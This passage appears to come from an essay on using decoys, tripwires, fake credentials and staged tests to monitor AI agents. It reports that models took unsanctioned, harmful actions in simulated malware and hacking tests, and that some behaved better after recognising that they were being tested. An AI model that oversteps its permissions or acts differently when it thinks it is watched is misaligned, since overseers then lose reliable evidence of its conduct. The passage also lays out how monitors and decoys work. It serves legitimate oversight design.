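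The argument about trust is based on reasoning about future models, with little experimental evidence. It also applies mainly to an AI with its own goals to bargain over, and Anthropic found no such goals in its incidents. For now, the argument is a good reason to avoid fake offers, which are rarely needed, but a weak reason to avoid decoys.

### When deception is hard to avoid

Some tests, such as letting an agent publish malware on PyPI, are too dangerous to run for real, so Anthropic simulated the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the test can't show what they would have done if they had mistaken a real environment for a fake one.

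Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs of AISI's hacking exercise. Newer models did better, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether they improved through training or because they recognized that they were in a test.

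Decoys in a live system need much less deception. An operator who leaves a fake key in a folder hasn't told the agent anything or made it a promise. This is only a partial defense, because the operator still wants anyone who finds the key to think it works. The defense is weaker for a fake tool, because the harness gives the agent a written description of something the tool can't do.

Operators can reduce the deception further by disclosing that decoys exist without saying where they are. Finnveden suggests telling models that some of what they have seen is false or misleading, without specifying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call this deception and expects it to preserve most of the benefit, partly because the most capable misaligned models would probably guess that some of it was fake anyway. But disclosure alone could strengthen an agent's excuse that it thought a suspicious key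 was harmless. A better notice would be: "Some credentials on this machine are decoys. Use only the ones your task gives you, and treat all of them as real."

### Designs ranked by deception

The designs below run from the least deception to the most:

| Design | What the agent may wrongly believe | What the operator can disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tripwire on a real boundary, such as edits to the tests | Nothing | Everything, including where it is |
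| Random string outside the sandbox | Almost nothing, because the string has no meaning | That such strings exist |
| Fake key among real ones | That the key opens something | That some keys are fake |
| Fake tool | That its description is true | That some tools are fake |
| Invented ticket in a work queue | That a customer needs help | That some tickets are tests |
| Staged scenario | That the whole situation is real | That some sessions are tests |
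| Fake offer from the developer | That the developer will keep a promise | Very little, because disclosure casts doubt on genuine offers |

Monitoring real keys instead of planting fake ones deceives the agent less, but it can be riskier. If an agent uses a fake key, the operator gets an alarm and loses nothing, while an alarm on a real key may go off only once the agent has real access. The risk is much smaller if the harness can check and refuse the action before it runs, as it does when the tests are read-only. Fakes are therefore most useful where the operator can't block the real action, or doesn't know which route the agent would take.
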